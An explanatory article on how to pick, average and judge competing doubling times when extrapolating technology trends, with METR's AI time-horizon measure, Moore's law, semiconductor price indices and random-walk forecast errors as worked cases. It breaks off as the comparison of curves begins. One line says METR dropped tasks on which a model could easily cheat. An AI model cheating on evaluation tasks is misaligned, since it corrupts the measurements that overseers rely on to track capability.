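# Choosing between competing doubling times when extrapolating a technology trend

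## What a doubling time is and why the choice matters

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. Engineers, economists and forecasters use doubling times to summarize how fast a technology improves, as measured by, for instance, the number of components that fit on a computer chip or the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. They estimate the doubling time from past data and extrapolate to predict when the technology will reach a given level. Fitting the data again with newer points or a later starting date can give a different doubling time, and the resulting forecasts can soon differ by years. The forecaster then has to choose one doubling time, combine the two, or explain why they differ.

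### Exponential growth, doubling time and rate

Growth is exponential when a quantity gains the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Something that starts at 100 and grows 41% a year reaches 141 after one year, about 200 after two and about 400 after four. The yearly gains get larger and larger, but the doubling time stays at two years throughout. With N₀ for the starting quantity, T for the doubling time and t for the time elapsed:

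N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line. This is why people plot technology trends on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Exponential growth shows up there as a straight line, and a bend in the line means that the percentage growth has changed.

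The slope of the line, 1/T, is the rate: the number of doublings per year, or 365 divided by the doubling time in days. The factor by which the quantity grows in a year is 2^(365/T). A doubling time of 365 days means a factor of 2 a year, 182.5 days a factor of 4, and about 91 days a factor of 16, so halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth works for interest rates and populations but fails at these speeds. A quantity that doubles every 196.5 days grows by about 262% a year, and the shortcut would give a doubling time of 97 days, half the true figure.)

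Two measurements are enough to compute a doubling time, which is the time between them divided by the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Because real data scatter, analysts usually fit a line through all the points, choosing the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The fitting window is the period of past data used in the fit, and the lead time is the time from the present to the forecast date.

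### Moore's law

The best-known doubling time in technology concerns computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at how many components a manufacturer could put on one chip at the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the growth at roughly a factor of two per year and saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. That took him from about 50 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. (Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the starting figure should strictly be nearer 64 than 50. On a logarithmic scale the difference hardly shows.)

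Moore drew his line through just five data points (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). In 1975, by then at Intel, he judged that the industry had kept to the projection but cut his estimate of the future rate to one doubling every two years. Carver Mead, an engineering professor at Caltech, named the projection Moore's law. The revision greatly lowers long-range forecasts. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, yearly doubling leads to about 67 million after ten years, while doubling every two years leads to about 2 million.

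### METR's time horizon

METR (short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure of progress, the time horizon: the length, in skilled-human time, of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for the rest. Then AI systems attempted the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the human time rises, and for each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to that decline:

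probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The system therefore has an even chance of success when t equals h, and h is called its time horizon. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

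A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no prior knowledge of the project, so the horizon does not cover all two-hour jobs. Horizons for other kinds of work are very different. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put horizons on visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those on software.

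The level of a time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% reliability was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, though its doubling time was almost the same (204 days against 207). An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A bias that varies with task difficulty could make the slope wrong, for example if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler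 lacked the data to test that.

A single doubling time also makes sense only if growth is exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That supports a constant growth rate as a description of those six years, but it leaves open whether the years after 2024 follow the same trend.

### One starting point and three dates

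In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks and published three doubling times, which differ in where the fitting window starts: 196.5 days for a fit since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Changing the tasks also affected some of these figures; the fit since 2023 had given 165 days on the old set. The highest horizon in the new table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model Anthropic released on 24 November 2025.

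Suppose a forecaster starts from that model and asks when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about one working month. Kwa and colleagues chose this target partly because a month is roughly when a new employee finishes settling in and starts doing work worth their pay. 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times the model's 320 minutes, so the horizon has to double about five times (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97). Multiplying 4.97 by each doubling time gives the wait.

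| Fit starts in | Doubling time (days) | Rate (doublings per year) | Yearly factor | Days to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 1.86 | 3.6 | 976 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 2.79 | 6.9 | 650 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 4.12 | 17.4 | 440 | February 2027 |

From the same starting point, the slowest and fastest rates give dates for the same milestone that are almost 18 months apart. Each further doubling adds another 108 days to the gap. The disagreement looks even larger when comparing levels on a fixed date. In November 2027, two years after the start, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about 70 hours and the fastest about 1,600.

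The ratio between two exponential forecasts grows exponentially. Here the two rates differ by 2.26 doublings a year, so the ratio doubles every 161 days. METR's error bars on a single model have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so for about the first five months the forecasts differ by no more than the error in one measurement. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since a task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all their results together. Even so, a plan that depends on which rate is right may have to be made before there is enough data to tell them apart.

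These dates illustrate how much the choice of doubling time matters and are not a forecast. They depend on one model, whose horizon METR estimated at between 170 and 729 minutes with 95% confidence. Moving the start from one end of that range to the other shifts the date by about six months at the fast rate and about 14 months at the slow one. The date also depends on whether a forecaster starts from the latest record, which assumes that its lead over the old trend will last, or from the fitted line, which assumes that the lead will vanish. Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line, using a doubling time not far from the slowest in the table, and got a central date of mid-2029, about a year later than July 2028. Working back from mid-2029 puts their line at only about two hours in November 2025, well below Opus 4.5's horizon.

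The target of 167 hours is also difficult to measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of the target, are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Why rates are the thing to average

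A forecaster who trusts the slowest and fastest fits equally might want a figure in between. Averaging the two doubling times, 196.5 and 88.6 days, gives about 143 days. Averaging the two rates gives 2.99 doublings a year, or one every 122 days. In the example above, the trend reaches 167 hours in early November 2027 with a doubling time of 143 days, and in late July, more than three months sooner, with one of 122 days.

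To see why the two averages differ, suppose a trend runs for half a year at each pace. It completes 0.93 doublings in the slow half and 2.06 in the fast half, for a total of 2.99, which is the average of the two annual rates. A doubling time of 143 days, the average of the two doubling times, would give only 2.56. That average describes a trend that completes one doubling at each pace. Those two doublings take 285 days, and the slow one takes 69% of that time. Averaging doubling times therefore gives the slow pace more than twice the weight of the fast one, although the forecaster meant to treat them equally.

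The problem with averaging doubling times is clearer in an extreme case. If a trend stalls completely, its rate is zero and its doubling time is infinite. Averaging that with 88.6 days still gives infinity, so the fast estimate has no effect on the result. Averaging the rates gives half the fast rate, a doubling every 177 days, which is at least a sensible compromise. The fitting procedure also estimates the rate directly, as the slope of the line, and the doubling time is then calculated from it by division.

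The 143-day figure is properly used only to find the average arrival date when a forecaster believes that one of the two rates will hold throughout and that each is equally likely. That average is early November 2027. But such a forecaster should expect the milestone in either February 2027 or July 2028, so it seems better to report both dates than only their midpoint.

### What the forecaster has to decide

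Arithmetic can turn any doubling time into a date, but it cannot say which doubling time to use. That depends on four questions.

A change in the tasks, a few unusually strong models or the choice of starting year can make a steady trend look faster. Kwa and colleagues considered a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, but they had only seven frontier models to fit it to and put low confidence in it.

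METR's January table gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time fitted to data since 2023. The fit since 2024, which yields the most dramatic forecast, has no interval.

The estimates are hard to weight. The long window has more data, but much of it comes from models very different from current ones. The short window is more recent but has fewer data points. The estimates are also not independent, because all three fits include the models released since 2024.

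The choice also depends on whether the cause of the faster growth will last. A forecaster can be quite certain that the rate rose in 2024 without having a good reason to project the new rate to 2028. Kwa and colleagues expected that training AI systems to act as agents, and eventually using AI to automate AI research, would be more likely to speed the trend up, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

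## Why two fits to the same trend disagree

Two doubling times for one trend can differ because the technology started improving at a different rate. They can also differ because the fits define the quantity differently, include different systems, start at different dates or use different measuring methods. These differences are worth checking before running any statistics. A statistical test can detect a bend in the data, but a new measuring method can produce the same bend as a change in the technology.

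### How to tell the causes apart

The quickest check is to read the two definitions. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's own data on human testers but redefines the time horizon as the longest tasks on which a language model is still more reliable than those testers. Horizons of this kind double every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked instead at the work that OpenAI's own staff give to AI, and found task lengths growing much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. All of these figures can be correct, since they describe different things. If the gap appears when an analyst computes both quantities from the same raw results, the definition explains it, and the forecaster should use whichever quantity the question is about. (Moore's law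 has gone through several redefinitions too.)

A fit also depends on which systems it includes. METR fits its trend to a frontier series, which keeps only the best system at each date, while other analysts follow a single company or leave out models that a company uses only internally. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, and Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record. If two doubling times agree once both trends are refitted using only the systems they share, the choice of systems caused the disagreement.

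Starting dates are just as easy to test, by running each fit over the other's window. METR's three doubling times of January 2026 come from one set of scores, so they differ because their starting years differ. If the true rate were constant, a different starting year would change the result only through noise. A large gap between windows therefore means either that the rate changed or that a few models happen to skew a fit. Moving the start forward one model at a time can help show which. If dropping a single model changes the doubling time a lot, noise is the more likely explanation.

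To find out whether a new way of measuring explains the disagreement, someone has to measure the same systems both ways and see how the ratio of new score to old changes from older systems to newer ones. A constant ratio doesn't change the slope, but if the ratio is below one for old systems and above one for recent ones, the trend line gets steeper. The growth rate, in doublings per year, then rises by the number of doublings the ratio gains per year.

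If none of this accounts for the gap, the remaining explanation is that the rate really changed. In that case, the speed-up should also appear at about the same date in other measures of the same technology, preferably ones with different weaknesses, and it should continue in systems released after someone first pointed it out.

### METR's change of task suite

METR's January 2026 revision (TH1.1) comes close to a controlled experiment because METR scored some of the same models on both the revised set of tasks and the set from the original version (TH1). The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a widely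 used alternative from the UK AI Security Institute. The number of models fell from 33 to 14 because some were no longer available, some would have needed a lot of adaptation, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

| Fit starts in | Doubling time, TH1 (days) | Doubling time, TH1.1 (days) | Rate, TH1 (doublings per year) | Rate, TH1.1 (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
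| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 2.21 | 2.79 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 3.35 | 4.12 |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so the rate of progress rose by 26%. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is roughly the fall in the doubling time.

It rose because the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, rose by 29%, 55% and 11%. Under TH1, the later GPT-4 version, from November 2023, had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 138 minutes, which is 4.0 doublings in 21 months. Under TH1.1, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings.

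Dropping 19 models explains little or none of the change. METR's table gives both scores for seven models, and a line through just those seven has a doubling time of 174 days on the old suite and 138 on the new one, again a 26% increase in the rate. The new software doesn't explain the change either. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and switching to Inspect raised two horizons and lowered three, with no clear pattern by release date. On the new tasks, three models got almost identical horizons in both programs.

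The remaining explanations are the change in tasks and some random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite an improvement overall and accepts a slight change in what it is measuring. It also notes that 131 days lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but acknowledges that this offers limited reassurance. The interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from the old suite.

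METR's original doubling time of seven months and its January 2026 figure of 89 days come from fits with different start dates and different tasks, and the start date accounts for most of the gap. On the old tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 adds 1.49 doublings a year. Changing the tasks then adds another 0.77, so the start date accounts for about two thirds of the gap. If the tasks are changed first, the start date accounts for all of it, because the fit since 2019 gives about 196 days on either set of tasks. That fit stays the same partly because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

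### A mistake in the curve fitting

A change in the calculations can change a trend's slope even when the tasks and test results stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software for fitting S-shaped success curves penalized steep ones. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a fit from following noise too closely, but METR described this one as a modelling mistake in a note later that month.

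The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve fits those successes only if it crosses the 50% mark at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too high. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, the horizon comes out too low. Since weak models are mostly older and strong ones mostly recent, the penalty made growth look too fast. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

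The correction would lengthen the doubling time by only roughly 4%, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and a trend that doubles every 89 days gains more than eight doublings in two years. It also does not explain the difference between TH1 and TH1.1, because METR used the penalty for both.

The March note also tries other defensible choices, most of which reduce recent horizons too. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Excluding the tasks METR had made public cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. For other models the change was generally 5–10%. A rough correction for errors in the human times would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but make no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5.

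Estimates for the newest models are so sensitive because few tasks are hard enough to test them. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had made a similar complaint about the original suite: it had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the frontier was moving through in 2025. Measured human times are also scarcest for long tasks. METR successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the frontier would appear to have gained one extra doubling by late 2025. That is one of 13 doublings since GPT-2, but one of six or seven since the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In an earlier note, METR accordingly treats misjudged task lengths as a minor problem for the long-run trend, but one that could distort the acceleration in 2025.

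### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods common in educational testing that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They allowed any curve that never falls between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line. The best-fitting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

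This could make growth look fast while models crossed that range. Let a be a model's ability and f the curve that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty. The model's horizon h is the task length at which difficulty equals ability:

f(log₂ h) = a

As ability grows, the horizon grows at a rate that depends on the slope of the curve:

doublings of h per year = yearly gain in a ÷ slope of f at log₂ h

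The horizon grows quickly where the slope is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope between 2 and 30 minutes were a quarter of its value elsewhere. The 3.9 doublings in that range would then take about as long as one ordinary doubling. A line fitted to that period would show a doubling time a quarter as long as usual, even though ability was growing no faster.

METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so fits that start in 2023 or 2024 begin inside the flat stretch. The flatness may also help explain why the estimated horizons of the GPT-4 versions moved so much under TH1.1, because a small change in the tasks can move the 50% point a long way if difficulty barely depends on length.

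Even so, the flat stretch has probably not shortened METR's published doubling times by much. METR fits a straight line to the whole suite, which smooths over the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled estimates of ability matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore shows quite accurately how ability has grown, even where its numbers are poor estimates of task length. The extra-fast growth would appear in horizons read off the better-fitting curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result seems more worrying for future measurements, because METR needs longer tasks to keep up with the frontier and there is no particular reason for the relation to stay straight there. Another flat or steep stretch would change the apparent rate.

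In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The difference between a 28% and a 47% increase is only a fifth of a doubling, so the correction barely changes the trend line's slope.

That result is compatible with the 26% rise in the rate under TH1.1, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times for the tasks, while METR changed the tasks. In its March note, METR also considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the trend's slope, unless stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks.

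### The slowdown in semiconductor prices

Economists had a similar dispute about computer chips, except that the newer figures suggested a slowdown. The US Producer Price Index (PPI), an official measure of the prices producers receive, showed semiconductor prices falling rapidly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and then barely falling. An obvious explanation was that innovation in chips had slowed, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) doubted this in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* because the performance of microprocessors, the central processing units of computers, was still improving rapidly.

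They blamed the matched-model method, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics used for the microprocessor part of the index. This method compares each chip's price in one period with its price in the next, and averages the changes. It never compares an old chip directly with a new one, so it picks up an improvement only if the arrival of a better chip pushes down the price of older ones. Over the 2000s, the prices that Intel, the dominant manufacturer, posted for its chips came to change much less as the chips aged, so the method began to miss improvements.

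Suppose a chip costs $300 and scores 100 on a performance test, and Intel then releases another at $300 that scores 150. Buyers of the new chip pay $2 per point instead of $3, a fall of a third. If Intel cuts the old chip to $200 to keep it competitive, the matched-model method also measures a fall of a third. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the method measures no change, even though the technology has improved by the same amount.

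Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index instead, which uses a regression to separate the price of performance from the change in prices over time. In its simplest form the regression is

log(price) = a + b × log(performance) + d(year)

where b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and the change in d from one year to the next gives the change in price for a chip of fixed performance. Between 2009 and 2013, the preferred index of Byrne and colleagues fell by 42% a year, against 6% a year in the PPI. A price that falls by 42% a year halves in about 15 months. At 6% a year, it takes 11 years.

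The timing supports their diagnosis. All the measures fell quickly up to 2004, and the large gap opened only after Intel's pricing had changed. Virginia Postrel's *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* also reported that neither engineering measures of the chips nor tests of their performance on computing tasks showed any slowdown. If the technology had slowed enough to explain the PPI, these should have slowed too.

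The Federal Reserve (2015) published its own hedonic index for microprocessors, using Intel's wholesale price lists and benchmark scores. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later rebuilt Byrne and colleagues' model with comparable Intel data to understand where the 42% came from.

A hedonic index also has weaknesses. List prices may differ from what large customers pay, and any price includes the seller's profit margin, which can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against treating movements in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods. Official computer prices had also been falling slowly, which is odd if the chips inside were still getting cheaper so fast. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne and colleagues suspected that the computer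 index might have measurement problems too, but they had not yet shown it.

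## How uncertain a fitted rate is

A rate fitted to past data is an estimate, even if everyone agrees on what to measure and how. The standard error describes how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. To calculate it, an analyst must make an assumption about why the data points miss the trend line, and the two usual assumptions give very different standard errors.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

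Let yᵢ be the base-2 logarithm of the quantity in year i, so that an increase of 1 means one doubling. One model is a fixed line with independent scatter around it:

yᵢ = a + r × i + eᵢ

Here r is the true rate in doublings per year, and eᵢ is how far year i falls from the line. A deviation in one year has no effect on the next. Measurement errors often behave like this: a faulty reading puts one point too high and leaves the others alone. With n yearly points and a typical deviation of s, the standard error of the fitted slope is about

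s × √(12/n³)

Going from 5 points to 20 makes it eight times smaller, because the extra points average out the scatter and also lie further apart.

The other model is a random walk with drift:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + r + nᵢ

Each year's growth is r plus a random shock nᵢ, of typical size K, which is never undone. A better manufacturing process is a shock of this kind, since the following year's progress starts from the new level. The natural estimate of r is the average yearly change. Adding up the changes cancels every value between the first and the last, so over m years

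estimated rate = (last value − first value) / m

and its standard error is K/√m. Going from 5 years to 20 only halves it. Taking monthly measurements instead of yearly ones does not improve the estimate at all, because the shocks still have the same length of time to average out.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the random walk to the costs of many technologies. In their 38 years of data, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months, and K was about 0.35 halvings. The whole record gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 20 months for the halving time. A two-year stretch with the same average rate would give an interval from ten months to about four years, even if the forecaster knew K exactly.

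### Why a close fit does not settle the matter

R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for. It is close to 1 whenever growth is fast compared with the noise, whether the technology follows a random walk or scatters independently around a fixed line. Forecasters often take a high value as a sign that a trend is reliable, but it doesn't show which model is right. If a technology follows a random walk that gains two doublings a year on average, with a typical yearly shock of one doubling, a line through ten yearly points will have an R-squared of about 0.98. Independent scatter of 0.9 doublings around a fixed line rising at the same rate also gives about 0.98.

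The two models give quite different uncertainties for the rate. Under the fixed-line model, the standard error is 0.10 doublings a year, which gives a 95% interval of 164 to 206 days for the doubling time. Under the random walk, the standard error is 0.33 and the interval is 132 to 297 days. The usual formula in line-fitting software assumes independent scatter, so it gives the narrower interval whichever model is correct.

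A straight line can fit fairly well even when there is no trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with no drift on time. They got an R-squared of about 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and found that the conventional tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one.

The residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the line, are more informative than R-squared. Independent residuals switch sides of the line often, while those from a random walk stay on one side for long stretches. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that residuals from a random walk form false cycles with a period of about 0.83 of the sample length. A random walk whose true rate never changes can therefore look slow in one part of the fitting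 window and fast in another, which is a problem when comparing fits with different starting dates.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found signs of this in real data when they regressed the costs of 51 products and technologies on cumulative production. They used the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is near 2 for independent residuals and falls towards 0 when neighbouring residuals are similar. It was lower than the R-squared in about half the cases, which is a common warning of a spurious fit. Formal tests for a random walk are unreliable on series this short.

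Fitting a straight line to a random walk can make the growth rate look much more certain than it is. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated random walks of 100 periods, with average growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted straight lines to them. The usual formula gave an average standard error of 0.043 percentage points for the growth rate, but the fitted rates had a standard deviation of 0.515 percentage points, twelve times as large. The understatement grows with the square root of the number of data points; with ten, it is a factor of about 3.5.

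The opposite mistake is to treat data scattered around a fixed line as a random walk. When Clements and Hendry did this with simulated data, the reported standard error was ten times too large. Real data often contain both kinds of noise. An error in measuring one AI model's time horizon does not carry over to the next model, while a real advance usually does. The random-walk estimate of the rate uses only the first and last points, so an error in either affects it directly. A line fitted to all the points is less sensitive to such errors. In another simulation by Clements and Hendry, where nine tenths of each shock disappeared in the following period, the fixed line forecast better than the random walk in samples of fewer than 100 observations.

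They also tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993. The forecast intervals from the fixed line were generally too narrow, and those from the random walk were generally too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, while the fixed line did better at 75 and 100. According to *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a teaching note, most economists nevertheless find fixed-line intervals too optimistic, especially for long-range forecasts.

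Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk predicted technology costs better on average than a fitted line, particularly at short lead times. Past shocks are permanent in a random walk, so a forecast should also start from the latest value rather than from the fitted line.

### The formula for forecast errors

The random walk leads to a simple formula for the error of a forecast t years ahead. The actual value will be

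latest value + r × t + the next t shocks

and the forecast is

latest value + estimated rate × t

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives

error = t × (r − estimated rate) + the next t shocks

The standard error of the rate is K/√m, so the first part has a variance of K² × t²/m. The second part is a sum of t independent shocks, each with variance K², so its variance is K² × t. Past shocks determine the error in the rate and future shocks make up the rest, and because the two are independent, their variances add:

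forecast error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead from five years of history, the expression in brackets is 10 + 100/5 = 30. With 20 years of history, it is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the history cuts the error only from 5.5K to 3.9K. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would have a typical error of 3.2K, because the next ten shocks would still be unpredictable.

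The table gives the variance in multiples of K², with the typical error in multiples of K in brackets.

| Lead time | 2 years of history | 5 years of history | 20 years of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 (1.2) | 1.2 (1.1) | 1.05 (1.0) |
| 2 years | 4 (2.0) | 2.8 (1.7) | 2.2 (1.5) |
| 5 years | 17.5 (4.2) | 10 (3.2) | 6.25 (2.5) |
| 10 years | 60 (7.7) | 30 (5.5) | 15 (3.9) |

Future shocks and the error in the fitted rate contribute equally to the forecast's variance when the lead time equals the length of the history. Shocks matter more at shorter lead times, while the error in the rate matters more at longer ones because the same error is added every year. With two years of history and a lead time of ten years, the error in the rate accounts for five sixths of the variance.

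The formula treats K as known, but the forecaster also has to estimate it from the same history, and a short, calm stretch can make a technology look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using a Student distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. When they divided each error by the estimated K, the expected square was (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large as the formula gives. This factor is two with five yearly changes and infinite with three.

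### When good years come in runs

The formula also assumes that a good year is no more likely than a bad one to follow another good year. Technology costs don't seem to behave that way. Part of the reason may lie in how people compile the data, since averaging prices over each year makes successive changes resemble each other even when the underlying shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

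yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁ = r + vᵢ + θ × vᵢ₋₁

A positive θ (theta) means that an unusually good year tends to raise the next year's growth as well. Such shocks cancel out more slowly, so both parts of the forecast error grow. The corrected variance is

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is 0, this reduces to the simple formula. When θ is 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond preferred, the figure for ten years ahead rises from 30 to 51 with five years of history, and from 15 to 27 with twenty years. The typical error is about a third larger in both cases.

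Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match those of their hindcasts. The average of their estimates for individual technologies was only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They acknowledge that short series give poor estimates of θ, and that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. The higher value may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as trend breaks.

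### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. At every possible past date for each of the other 53, they estimated the rate and K from the preceding five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 with lead times of up to 20 years. They kept the window short to get as many forecasts as possible.

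To compare errors across technologies as different as beer and transistors, and across forecasts from one to twenty years ahead, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that lead time. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same Student distribution, and with θ at 0.63 they approximately did. Many of the forecasts overlap, which makes their errors far from independent, so Farmer and Lafond also simulated 10,000 datasets with the same structure. The real errors deviated from the predicted distribution by about as much as would be expected by chance. With θ at zero, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half.

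Costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at long lead times, although the bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead. Errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 years, about as much as the model predicts if true rates stay constant. Some of the series contain clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these, but the measured errors include the effect of the breaks, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

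The result is impressive for such a simple model, but the sample is odd. Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies mainly because data were available, and people are more likely to keep a long cost record for a product that succeeded. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are classed as chemical, mostly plastics, industrial chemicals and metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data stops in the early 1970s because it comes from a book published in 1972.

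Dropping the 13 technologies that did not improve is also questionable in a test of forecasting. The decision to drop them used the full record, including years a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so the test may have excluded technologies that improved for a while and then stalled. Repeating the analysis on random halves of the sample gave similar results, but the halves would have the same selection bias.

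Farmer and Lafond put more emphasis on a problem that has the opposite effect. Nearly all the series measure the cost or price of one unit, but the unit itself can change. A television in one decade is a different product from a television in the next, so the change in price leaves out much of the improvement. They expect cleaner data to make the forecasts more accurate, and regard their results as a lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be.

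### Which curve forecasts best

A forecaster could also try a different curve. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six curves on an overlapping set of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted every curve to the data available at each past date, then scored its forecasts.

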